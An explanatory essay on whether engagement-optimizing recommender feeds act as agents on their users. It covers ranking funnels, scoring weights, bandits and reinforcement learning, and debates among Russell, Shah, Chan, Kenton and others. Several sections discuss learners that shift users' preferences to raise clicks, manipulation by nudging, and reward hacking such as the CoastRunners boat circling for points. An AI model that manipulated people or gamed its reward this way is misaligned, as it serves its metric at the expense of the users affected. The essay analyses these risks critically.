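# Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems as Agents That Act on People

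## How a recommender ranks a feed and learns from clicks

A recommender is the whole system that chooses and orders what a person sees on a social feed, video site or shopping site. Most large recommenders rank items by expected engagement, measured by behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Some writers consider such a system already an agent acting on its users, in the sense that it pursues a goal, affects people directly, has effects over months and finds its own ways to reach that goal, while others consider it only a predictor of the next click.

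Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both relied on collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar purchases bought. Social platforms adopted the technique only in the 2010s. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, contained no machine learning. Engineers set by hand how much the closeness of a friend, the type of post and its age counted. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recounts this history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Since EdgeRank, companies have used learned models to predict what each user will do, but people still decide which behaviour counts and for how much.

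### One feed request, step by step

When a user opens a feed, billions of items may be eligible, and no company can run its best model on all of them in the time a page takes to load. Platforms therefore use a funnel, which narrows the items in stages. Meta (2023) described the funnel behind Explore, the part of Instagram where people discover posts from accounts they don't follow.

The funnel starts with candidate selection, or retrieval. Several sources each pull hundreds of items from the pool, such as trending posts, locally popular posts, and posts that resemble ones the user has liked or saved. One source is a "two tower" network, which consists of a neural network for the user and another for the item. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and engineers train the pair so that the two lists are close together when the user is likely to engage with the item. Because the item's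 numbers do not depend on the user, Meta can compute them in advance and search for those closest to the user's numbers when a request arrives. This makes retrieval fast, but the network cannot use data on the user's interactions with the item or its author, which Meta regards as usually the most powerful signal. According to Meta's public product description, *Instagram Explore AI system*, the retrieval stage passed on up to 1,500 items as of June 2026.

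A light model then cuts the list to 100 items. Meta trains it to predict which items the heavier model that runs next would rank highest, so it predicts users' behavior only indirectly.

The heavier model is the ranker, a learned model that scores candidate items for one user at one moment. For each remaining item, it estimates the probability of each kind of engagement separately. The Explore list includes liking a post, saving it, following its author, watching more than 95% of a video, leaving a reel within three seconds and clicking "Not Interested". X, formerly Twitter, first released the code of its current feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. In the notes to the May release, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including blocking, muting and reporting a post's author. X's ranker uses the user's engagement history but scores each candidate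 without access to the others, which X says makes scores consistent and easier to cache. The ranker therefore cannot build a sequence, for instance by placing a dull post before a gripping one.

The recommender next collapses the probabilities into one number by a weighted sum:

Score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Unwelcome reactions have negative weights. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30, and two posts are candidates for the top place.

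| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Post B | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.30 + 0.075 + 0.06 = 0.435 |

Post B will collect three times as many likes per viewer, yet post A ranks first because of the weights. If the engineers cut the share weight to 1.5, A still leads, by 0.415 to 0.378. If they also cut the comment weight to 5, B moves ahead, by 0.328 to 0.215. A share weight of 30 is realistic, since Facebook once counted a reshare as thirty likes in the score it called "meaningful social interactions". Narayanan noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), also for the Knight Institute, that Twitter kept its weights outside the code because it changed them so often. He cautioned that doubling a post's score does not double its reach, since reach depends on how users respond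 and how the system responds in turn.

Filters remove posts that the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts that break the rules. Some filters run before scoring and others after. Once posts are scored, Meta lowers items with poor integrity scores and can forbid two posts in a row from one author. X reduces a post's score if its author already appears in the list. If the post just above A were by the same author, and this rule halved A's score to 0.35, post B would overtake A.

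The app then shows the feed and logs what the user does. The log is skewed because it covers only what the recommender selected and because people pay more attention to the top of a list than the bottom. A click on the first post is therefore weaker evidence of taste than a click on the sixth. Engineers have to correct for this skew before they train on the data.

In retraining, the engineers feed the log back into the ranker. For each item shown, let *y* be 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and let *p* be the probability that the ranker gave. The usual training loss is

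Loss = −[*y* × log *p* + (1 − *y*) × log(1 − *p*)]

and training adjusts the model to make the loss small over millions of rows. An ignored post with a forecast of 0.02 costs about 0.02; a clicked post with the same forecast costs about 3.9. Nothing in this calculation pays the model for causing a click, only for having forecast it. The preference for clicks enters one step later, when the recommender sorts by the weighted sum. This is the technical core of the view that a ranker is a mere predictor, and it holds for the ranker taken alone. In operation, though, Meta retrained its Explore models as often as every hour, so the choices of one hour supply the data for the next.

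The ranker does only part of the optimization. A slower process around it adjusts the system's settings. Meta describes "literally hundreds" of these, including the weights in the sum and the number of items each source supplies. Its engineers choose a goal metric and the losses they will tolerate on other metrics. A search method called Bayesian optimization then tests settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month, and moves towards those that do best. A process like this, which keeps or discards versions of a learner based on their results over a longer period, is called an outer loop.

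### How good the predictions are

Users scroll past most recommended posts. In 2023, Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He attributed the low rates to the difficulty of predicting individual behavior, not to the software. Socialinsider, the analytics firm whose 2022 TikTok study he cited, has since published newer figures. Its *2026 Social Media Benchmarks* (Cucu, 2026) drew on 70 million posts and reported 2025 engagement rates of 3.70% on TikTok, 0.48% on Instagram, 0.15% on Facebook and 0.12% on X. By the second quarter of 2026, these rates had fallen to 2.70%, 0.45%, 0.13% and 0.10%, respectively, according to the firm's quarterly update, *2026年ソーシャルメディアベンチマーク*. The firm writes for brands and describes the TikTok rate in that update as "by followers", so its figures do not measure the chance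 that a given viewer will react.

A low engagement rate doesn't mean the forecast is bad. If an event happens once in a hundred showings, a ranker that gives it a 1% chance is accurate. A platform needs to put a hundred candidates in the correct order, and improvements in that order look small from outside. Meta (2026) used a far larger model, comparable in scale to a large language model, for its Instagram ads and reported a 5% rise in the click-through rate and a 3% rise in conversions, such as purchases, among the users it targeted. If the 5% is relative, a click-through rate of 1% would have risen to 1.05%. These are the company's own figures, and they cover ads, not ordinary posts.

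Viewing data give a recommender more positive signals than likes do. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) paid 347 TikTok users for copies of their histories, which covered 9.2 million video views from July 2020 to February 2022. The participants watched 45% of videos to the end and left 24% before a fifth of the video had played. Over their first 120 days of use, the share of videos they liked from accounts they did not follow rose from 6% to 12%, while the share they finished hardly changed.

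The flat completion rate surprised the researchers, who had expected it to rise as the system gathered data on each person. They suggested that predicting what someone will watch to the end may be hard, or that TikTok may mix in videos it expects people to skip because the mixture keeps them on the app longer, much as intermittent rewards keep gamblers playing. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and ordinary diversity rules or trial showings of unfamiliar material would produce the same pattern. The findings are also limited because about half the participants lived in Africa and the researchers inferred viewing times from the gaps between one video and the next.

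Narayanan argues that recommenders are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate. They are good at finding posts that very many people will like and at matching niche posts to the users who will want them. By his estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Over that many choices, even a slight improvement in ordering is worth a great deal to the company.

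### From predicting to choosing

A recommender that always shows the items with the highest scores learns little about the rest. A contextual bandit deals with this by design. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, and the problem from a gambler who must find the best machine while playing. At each turn the learner receives a context *x* (the user, the device, the time of day), picks an action *a* (an item to show) and gets a reward *r* (a click, say). It keeps an estimate *r̂*(*x*, *a*) of the reward for each pairing. A simple version, with a small number ε such as 0.05, follows this rule:

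with probability 1 − ε, show the item with the highest *r̂*(*x*, *a*); with probability ε, show a random candidate

One showing in twenty then serves as an experiment. Contextual bandits thus partly automate A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. A bandit selects actions as well as making forecasts, and it selects some actions only to gather information. But it assumes that its choices don't affect later contexts, so what it shows today doesn't change the users who arrive tomorrow. A bandit is therefore a myopic learner, trained only on the immediate result of each choice.

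Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. In the standard formulation, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, apply to recommendation, the state *S* is the sequence of items the user has interacted with so far. The action *A* is the next recommendation, the reward *R* is the user's feedback, and a set of transition probabilities describes how each action leads to the next state. (The survey leaves bandits out because they differ from full reinforcement learning.) The learner tries to maximize the return, a sum over the steps to come:

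*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much weight the learner gives to later rewards. At 0, the learner is myopic and counts only the immediate reward.

Suppose a recommender must choose between two videos. The first earns a reward of 1, after which the user closes the app. The second earns 0.6, and the user stays for two more videos worth 0.6 each. With γ at 0, the first video has the higher value, 1 against 0.6. With γ at 0.9, the second is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63, so it ranks higher. The order changes at a γ of roughly 0.46. The sum includes later rewards regardless of why they arrive. If showing an item changes the user's tastes and the new tastes bring more clicks, those clicks count towards the item that made the change, whereas a bandit would not give the item that credit.

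Q-learning is one way to find good actions under this scheme. It estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [*R* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move it leaves open. After each interaction the learner shifts its old estimate a small fraction α of the way towards the right-hand side. Suppose the estimate for a video is 0.5, the user's reaction is worth 0.2, the best next option has an estimated value of 0.8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92 and the estimate rises to 0.542. With γ at 0 the target is only 0.2 and the estimate falls to 0.47. The same lukewarm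 reaction raises the video's standing in one system and lowers it in the other.

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, skips the table of values and adjusts the policy directly. A policy π is a rule that gives each item a probability of being the next one shown, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it. When a session ends, the learner goes back over each choice and applies

θ ← θ + α × *G* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ)

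The last term is the direction in which a small change of θ makes the chosen item more likely, and the return *G* scales the step in that direction. For example, if two items are equally likely to be shown and α is 0.1, a return of 2 after showing one of them raises its probability from 0.50 to about 0.55. A return of 0.2 would raise it only to 0.505. Over many sessions, choices followed by high returns become more likely and displace the others.

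Both methods are model-free, meaning they have no model of how users move from one state to the next. They do not choose actions by simulating a user's future. Later results affect the current choice only through statistics learned from past sessions, so a learner of this type can come to favour actions with delayed rewards without having anything like a plan.

The survey argues that reinforcement learning often outperforms ordinary supervised prediction. On two sets of Amazon shopping data, a reinforcement learning method called PGPR included the right item in its list in 14.6% of cases for beauty products and 7.0% for clothing, compared with 9.3% and 1.9% for the best supervised method. The gap is large, but these tests compare recommendations with behaviour already on record, so the recommendations could not have influenced the shoppers. The results show that PGPR predicts better, but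 not whether it gains anything from steering shoppers.

### The next click, the session and the return visit

Engagement can be measured on three time scales, which are often confused in arguments about recommenders. The shortest is the next click, which the platform can observe within seconds for every item shown. The session lasts from opening the app to closing it. Retention is whether, and how soon, the user comes back on later days. Narayanan attributes the dominance of clicks to convenience. A company may care most about revenue and loyal users, but it has no good way to connect one ranking decision to either, whereas it sees the reaction to each post immediately.

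A myopic system can still account for longer time scales if the outcome it predicts spans them. Explore's models estimate how likely a user is to scroll through an unusually long chain of posts, and Meta sets one such threshold at the 80th percentile of posts per session. A ranker that predicts this outcome for each post can favour posts that tend to precede long sessions, even without a discount factor. How much this happens is unclear, because the signals that Meta lists for these predictions mostly concern the user, such as recent time spent on Explore. A signal that is the same for every candidate post can affect their order only in combination with features of the posts.

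Long-term effects on return visits are harder to measure. An A/B test can show within days whether a change to the algorithm alters how many people open the app, but a company can rarely run a test long enough to learn which of the many changes it made over six months drove people away. In one long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Notifications reach people who have left the app, and Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes how Instagram selects them with the same family of ranking models it uses for the feed. In the TikTok data of Zannettou and colleagues, average daily viewing rose from 29 minutes on the first day to over 50 after 120 active days, but these figures leave out everyone who had quit, because every participant was still using the app when the study recruited them.

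How much the discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards depends on what counts as a step. The median participant in that study watched about 90 videos a day. If each video is one step and γ is 0.9, a reward one day away keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its value. At 0.99 it keeps about 40%, but a reward a week away keeps only 0.2%, and keeping half of that reward's value requires a γ of about 0.999. If the engineers instead treat each daily visit as one step, a γ of 0.9 keeps nearly half the value of a reward a week away.

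## Conceptual arguments for and against calling a recommender an agent

A ranker that predicts the next click and a reinforcement learner rewarded for return visits may show a user much the same feed. Whether either is an agent depends on the definition of the term, which researchers disagree about. Some require only that a system's choices serve a goal, while others also require plans or intentions.

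### Four characteristics, applied to a feed

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it shows, particularly in combination. They decline to draw a line between agents and other systems. They use "agency" only for algorithms and leave aside consciousness and moral agency.

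Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. Engineers at Meta or X specify a good deal, including the weights in the score and the filters, but not which posts will make a particular person comment. Training finds the patterns that predict this, so a feed has some underspecification, though far less than a program that receives a goal and works out every step.

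Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. Feeds rate high because no employee approves their order before the user sees it. One could object that the user is the human in between, since nothing happens until they click. Chan and colleagues call a program that compiles a literature review from a single request more agentic than a search engine, whose user has to type queries and open papers. A feed needs no query but still leaves the clicking to the user. The objection fails for harms that come from exposure, though, because the user is then the one affected and not a check on the system.

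Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. A recommender that sorts posts by a weighted sum of expected engagement fits this definition almost exactly. The ranker inside it has a different objective, which is to forecast engagement accurately.

Most of the dispute concerns long-term planning. Chan and colleagues define it as the degree to which designers build or train a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, "and/or make predictions over a long time horizon". Because of the "and/or", a model that estimates whether a user will return next week would have some long-term planning even if its recommendations did not depend on one another. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) adopted the four characteristics for a public database of deployed agents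 but defined this one more strictly, requiring that the system reason about how to approach a problem, construct plans and execute them step by step. Ordinary feeds don't do this, and even a recommender trained by Q-learning or REINFORCE does not meet the stricter definition, since neither method constructs a plan.

Casper and colleagues also required systems in the index to be able to accomplish a diverse range of tasks and to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot. A feed ranker would meet neither requirement. Specialists in recommendation have also begun to use "agent" for a new kind of system. *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a 2026 roadmap for the field, describes an "agent as recommender" that interprets what the user intends, keeps track of the user over time, chooses actions that may include calls to outside tools, and writes the reply. The roadmap contrasts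 such systems with the conventional recommendation pipeline.

Chan and colleagues make cautious claims about recommenders. They say social media may contribute to mental health problems, political polarization and fake news, but note that there is evidence on both sides for many of these harms. They concede that many of the harms do not involve an algorithm trained for long-run results. They are also concerned about reinforcement learning, because a system trained for long-run results has an incentive to change users' preferences, beliefs or psychology if doing so raises its score. They report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify have used recommenders trained this way in live products.

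The same paper also says that reinforcement learning systems able to make open-ended decisions over long horizons have not yet been widely deployed to the public. The two statements are compatible only if a recommender's decisions are not open-ended, which is a fair description of a program that picks posts from a list inside one app. By the paper's own account, then, the harms most often blamed on social media are poor evidence about what long-horizon agents do, because many of those harms may have arisen without such agents.

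### Russell's argument and two doubts

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that feeds already act on their users. He held that an algorithm designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown, does better by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable than by simply showing them what they like to click on, because it is easier to supply predictable users with items they will click. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He wrote that the algorithm, "like any rational entity", learns to modify its environment, in this case a human mind, to increase its own reward. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

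The argument rests on two empirical claims, that extreme users are more predictable and that feeds can make people extreme, and a technical claim that the learner discovers this and exploits it. Suppose a user clicks on one post in ten, and a few weeks of narrower material would raise this to three in ten. Over the next hundred posts, the change would produce twenty extra clicks, so a learner that received credit for them could lose some clicks at first and still gain overall. A myopic learner would not sacrifice immediate clicks for later ones. Russell's description of a rational entity therefore fits a reinforcement learner with a long horizon much better than it fits a next-click ranker. Whether even the long-horizon learner gains by changing users is a question for mathematical models.

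Zach Groff, an economist, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could and would do what Russell described, but doubted that it was happening already. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain a present-day algorithm got from doing so would be lost in the noise or be negligible next to the gain from showing people what they already like. He also distinguished introducing people to new things from changing their preferences, a distinction missing from Russell's account. If a video site introduces someone to a new channel, that person will probably click on later videos from it, so the algorithm has an incentive to make introductions that lead to long chains of viewing. But the person may still want exactly the same kinds of things as before, having only learned of something new.

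In the broad sense, a preference shift is any change in what a user likes or chooses that the recommender caused, such as watching a new channel. Russell's argument depends on a narrower sense, in which the user's tastes themselves change. A finding that people's viewing changes after a recommendation supports the broad claim but not the narrow one, and most logs of user behaviour are not enough to tell the two apart.

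Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt when explaining why he was unconvinced that work on recommenders would help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He argued that the core of the alignment problem is a system that acts deliberately and intentionally and makes plans in new situations, and that recommenders do neither. This is accurate for the feeds described so far, but less accurate for the newer designs in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, some of which divide a recommendation among several programs, including a planner.

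By Shah's criterion, a recommender lacks what in his view makes advanced AI dangerous, but it could still be harmful. He is sceptical about harm for a separate reason. When a commenter argued that companies have an obvious incentive to spend billions on reinforcement learners that keep users on their platforms, Shah replied that such armchair reasoning only justifies raising the hypothesis. The data he had seen did not favour it, though he allowed that better data might exist. Another participant thought some of the armchair theories were plausible enough to believe until data contradicted them. Shah considered an armchair theory about technologies used by billions of people only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts.

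His standard applies to both sides. Groff's judgement that noise would swamp any gain from changing users is also an armchair theory, though a modest one, and Shah summarized his own position as nobody knowing whether recommenders pose a major problem. In 2019 Russell presented his claim as fact, but neither his argument nor the technology he described could establish it without measurements.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

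Daniel Dennett proposed the best-known test of agency that does not depend on planning. He held that people can treat a thing as an agent, or take the "intentional stance" toward it, when doing so helps them understand and predict its behaviour. Treating a feed as if it were trying to get clicks helps people predict that it will show gripping headlines, which it usually does. But someone who knows the scoring formula can predict the same thing without describing the feed as trying to do anything, and the intentional stance alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

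*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes Dennett's idea that reasons move agents testable by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would choose by a different rule if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water as well as a valve, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

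"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities of getting the cheese swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts to go left. This change in behaviour shows both that the mouse is an agent and which outcome it is after.

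Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that in most reinforcement learning the training process is an agent but the resulting policy generally isn't, because it stops adapting when training ends.

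Like the thermostat, a ranker that engineers have stopped training follows a fixed rule. Its recommendations still change because the user's recent history is one of its inputs, so a person who stops clicking on football will see less of it. This can look like adaptation, but if clicks on football came to predict boredom instead of interest, the ranker would keep recommending football to people who clicked on it.

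The combination of ranker and sorting rule passes the test once retraining is included, with clicks as its goal. Meta's engineers retrained the Explore models as often as every hour. If users everywhere began to ignore outraged posts, the next rounds of training would lower the forecasts for such posts, and the feed would show fewer of them.

A recommender that changes its users does not necessarily aim to change them. To test for that aim, an experimenter has to alter only the later effects of recommendations, keep users' immediate reactions the same, and check whether the recommender's choices change. Suppose clip A has a click probability of 0.10 and no later effect, while clip B has a click probability of 0.08 but gives the user a taste that yields, on average, 0.05 extra clicks the next day. A learner trained on immediate clicks shows A and still shows A when B's effect on taste is removed,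 so that effect played no part in its choice. A reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.9 per day values B at 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125 and shows it, but switches to A when the effect is removed. This learner was therefore aiming at the change in taste, at least as a means to clicks.

| System | Adapts if immediate reactions change? | Adapts if only later effects on users change? |
|---|---|---|
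| Ranker, frozen after training | No | No |
| Ranker retrained on next clicks | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learner still in training, discount factor above 0 | Yes | Yes, as far ahead as the discount factor reaches |
| Ranker with an outer loop of month-long tests | Yes | Yes, if the effects appear within the month |

Kenton and colleagues distinguish the incidental influence of a decision from influence that a system aims to have, and they propose counterfactual adaptation as the test for the second kind. A next-click ranker can have a great deal of incidental influence. If its recommendations shift people's tastes, the next round of training will follow the new tastes, and the recommendations may shift them again. This loop can change users' tastes a great deal without any part of it aiming at that change. An outer loop of long tests is different because settings that change users in ways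 that raise the goal metric will tend to win, whatever the ranker was trained on.

A weakness of the test is that almost any designed object becomes part of an agent once the creation process counts. Facebook's hand-written EdgeRank formula passes because its engineers would have written a different formula if users had behaved differently, even though people did all the adapting. Whether a recommender counts as an agent therefore depends on where one draws the boundary around the system, and the widest boundary includes the company.

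*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also criticises the method of Kenton and colleagues because it can give different answers for what is essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller draws certain variables separately. The paper adds that agency comes in degrees, so a continuous measure suits it better than a yes or no. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nonetheless bases "functional agency" on the definition, partly because many rival definitions use terms such as "action" and "goal" that are themselves undefined.

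### Software agents, social machines and manipulation

A group of philosophers and computer scientists called recommenders agents well before the four characteristics appeared. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) defines an intelligent software agent as a program that uses a model of its environment to take actions that achieve its goals, while gathering information to improve the model. In the cases it studies, the environment is a human user, and the program's reward depends on what the user does. The program therefore gains reward by steering the user, whether or not the user benefits.

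They require no planning. They point out that a modern learning agent often relies on model-free methods such as Q-learning. Training or A/B testing may happen to find a rule of thumb that works very well on people, which the system then exploits. This directly answers Shah's point about deliberation, since a program can exploit a human weakness without representing it as a weakness.

Their analysis sorts the ways of steering into four:

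- coercion, which removes options, as when a user cannot skip an advertisement;
- deception, which misrepresents what an option will bring, as clickbait does;
- trading, which offers something the user values in return for the click;
- nudging, which exploits biases and habits without misrepresenting anything.

The examples depend heavily on what counts as part of the agent. Designers decide that users can't skip an advertisement, and the people who post misleading headlines write them. The ranker contributes to deception by promoting the headlines that attract clicks. At their best, recommenders trade with users. Nudging is the clearest case of steering by the algorithm itself, because a learner that receives only click data cannot distinguish interest from compulsion. Burr and colleagues treat lasting changes in the user separately, as second-order effects that may arise unintentionally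 from long exposure while the program pursues a short-term goal.

Three years later, two members of that group argued for a broader definition of the agent. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, describe platforms as social machines, in which people carry out some of the subtasks. On their view, the agent on a video site consists of the algorithm and its users, whose many small choices supply the judgements that the software cannot make. They compare it to an ant colony, whose overall behaviour comes from the interaction of parts that do not control it. The users may want information while the machine as a whole maximizes viewing time or advertising revenue.

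They also address the objection that the company sets the goal. They argue that a system can be autonomous even if an outsider sets its goal, as long as it makes its own choices in pursuing that goal. They contrast recommenders with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers pay workers to do small tasks such as tagging photos. Someone outside the Mechanical Turk system decides which tasks the workers do, so the system lacks autonomy.

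The difficulty is that their definition is easy to meet. A system is goal-driven if it chooses among actions, its choices depend on its earlier interactions, and on average it does better than chance at bringing about some outcome. A shop's weekly bestseller list, compiled by counting sales, meets all three conditions, since it responds to past purchases and sells more books than a random list would. Recommenders are therefore agents under this definition, but that doesn't show they are dangerous, because the definition also covers bestseller lists, which few people worry about.

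Michael Klenk argues in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* that newsfeed algorithms manipulate people. He defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator intends someone to do something but doesn't try to reveal the reasons for doing it. In this sense, a mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed is manipulating him. Klenk argues that a program that aims to maximize a given behaviour is also manipulative, because that aim crowds out any aim of revealing reasons. He thinks this can be known before collecting any data. He acknowledges that he is assuming such programs are agents in the relevant sense, and he defends the assumption only as a useful way to explain what they do.

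Accounts of manipulation usually require an intention or an attitude. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Joris Graff (2025) argues that we cannot safely attribute either to a social media company, its employees or its algorithm. A company may not have intentions, and its public statements are poor evidence of any it does have. An employee may sincerely deny having intended an outcome that no individual foresaw. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is too controversial to support a case against the platform.

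Graff imagines a woman called Alice who scrolls past photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home, sees an advertisement for a concert and buys tickets. If a friend had happened to invite her to the concert at that moment, she would have been no less dissatisfied, yet nobody would accuse him of manipulation. Graff considers a test by Pepp and colleagues that accounts for the difference, under which an act is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps explain why it occurred. The friend would have invited Alice anyway, whereas the feed was arranged as it was because feeds like it get people like Alice to click.

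This test is close to the one Kenton and colleagues use, and a real feed might not pass it. Graff notes that platforms tend to use separate algorithms for posts and for advertisements. If so, the algorithm that chose the party photos may not have received any credit for the tickets, and the sequence that moved Alice could be a coincidence. Graff also sees a problem in that nobody can usually explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output. He therefore sets intention aside and asks whether a platform predictably puts its users' autonomy at risk when it could refrain. This makes the wrong a form of negligence, so the argument no longer requires the recommender to be an agent.

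### Is picking from other people's posts a choice of means?

People who deny that recommenders are agents often point out that a recommender cannot write a post, send a threat or offer a bribe. It can only pick from what users and advertisers have uploaded.

However, choosing from a fixed menu does not rule out agency. Chan and colleagues cite move 37, the apparently confusing move that helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as evidence that systems can find solutions people would not have found. AlphaGo was also choosing from a fixed menu, the legal points on a 361-point board. The move was a choice of means because it contributed to a win many moves later. A feed draws on a pool far larger than a Go board, containing flattery, rumour, outrage and grief, so a system free to arrange these over weeks would have many means available.

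Most feeds have much less freedom than that. X's ranker, as described earlier, cannot show one post to prepare for another, and engineers choose the sources of candidates. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) separates a recommendation layer, which matches users with items and ranks the items, from an orchestration layer, which chooses tools, coordinates programs and manages memory. In a conventional feed, people make the orchestration decisions when they design the system, and the software only carries them out.

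The people who post also do some of the searching for ways to increase engagement. They watch what spreads and make more of it, so a ranker that favors posts that draw comments will eventually have more provocative posts to choose from, even if its scoring rule never changes. This can happen without anyone at the company asking for it, and the ranker only scores posts. The description of platforms as social machines fits this process better than it fits the ranker alone.

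A recommender therefore chooses means in a limited sense when it picks posts. Its learned ranker works out which content will draw a reaction from which person, something its engineers did not know and could not have written down. It does not decide what kinds of action are available or whether today's choice should be made for the sake of next month's. Establishing how far people at the companies made those other choices requires documentary evidence.

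### What harm requires

The dispute over the word "agent" would matter less if everyone agreed on which harms depend on whether a recommender is one. Some harms would need something like planning. For example, to lead a person gradually from mild political material to extreme material, getting fewer clicks at the start in exchange for more at the end, a feed would have to select early items for their effect on later clicks. Reinforcement learning could produce such a sequence even without a plan in the ordinary sense, whereas a myopic learner, which optimizes only for immediate clicks, could produce it only by accident. Evidence for this kind of harm would therefore have to show that the system passed up clicks it could have had, not only that users became more extreme.

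Other harms require only a wrong goal and a lack of supervision. Chan and colleagues describe a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded points, so instead of finishing the race it circled endlessly in a spot where it could collect them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it becomes more common as models grow, because more capable models find more loopholes. Clickbait is a version of it. A company wants satisfied customers but rewards clicks, so it gets headlines that disappoint the people who open them. A ranker that optimizes only for the next click can cause this harm. Such harm is also easier to correct, for example by giving "Not Interested" responses a negative weight, provided that the company looks for it and is willing to lose the clicks.

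Some harms can also arise without a system that pursues a goal. In the criticism quoted above, Shah describes a podcast in which Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, blamed companies' competition for attention for a range of social ills. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp, a messaging service, had neither advertisements nor a recommender and yet had bad outcomes too. Harris agreed and said that WhatsApp was causing mass lynchings. Shah rightly found it odd that Harris offered this in support of his case, since it shows that rumours can lead to killings without an algorithm to promote them. A chronological feed can also make people envious, angry or sleepless.

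A harm such as polarization could come from a learner that is rewarded for increasing it, a ranker that promotes whatever gets comments, or people who forward angry messages to their friends. Evidence that users are polarized does not show which of these caused it. Attributing the harm to optimization requires a comparison with a feed that does not optimize, and attributing it to anything like long-term agency requires a further comparison with a feed that optimizes only the next click.

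A system's sophistication does not determine how much harm it does. Chan and colleagues observe that many low-stakes decisions can add up to lasting damage that is hard to repair, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. A next-click ranker whose rankings depart slightly from what is good for people, and which serves hundreds of millions of them every day, could do more harm than a system that plans skilfully but has a few thousand users.

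### Agency and blame

Critics object on political grounds that calling a recommender an agent allows the company behind it to present itself as a bystander. Several writers whom Chan and colleagues discuss call AI agency a myth that hides human agency, and with it the responsibility of the people who built the system. Two of them, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the belief that AI systems came to be what they are without human intervention. Russell's account is open to this criticism because he attributes the near collapse of democratic politics to a few lines of code, with "a helping hand from some humans".

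Chan and colleagues agree with these critics about who is responsible, but disagree about whether to call the system an agent. They argue that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility onto it, just as a company that hires negligently is liable when its employee causes harm, even though the employee is an agent. They add that blame should extend beyond individual developers to economic incentives and company culture. They also think that denying that software can have agency is harmful, because people who do so will not notice when they are handing over their own.

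The reply is logically sound and has some support from research on attitudes. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible. But a company's lawyers and publicists might not observe the distinction so carefully.

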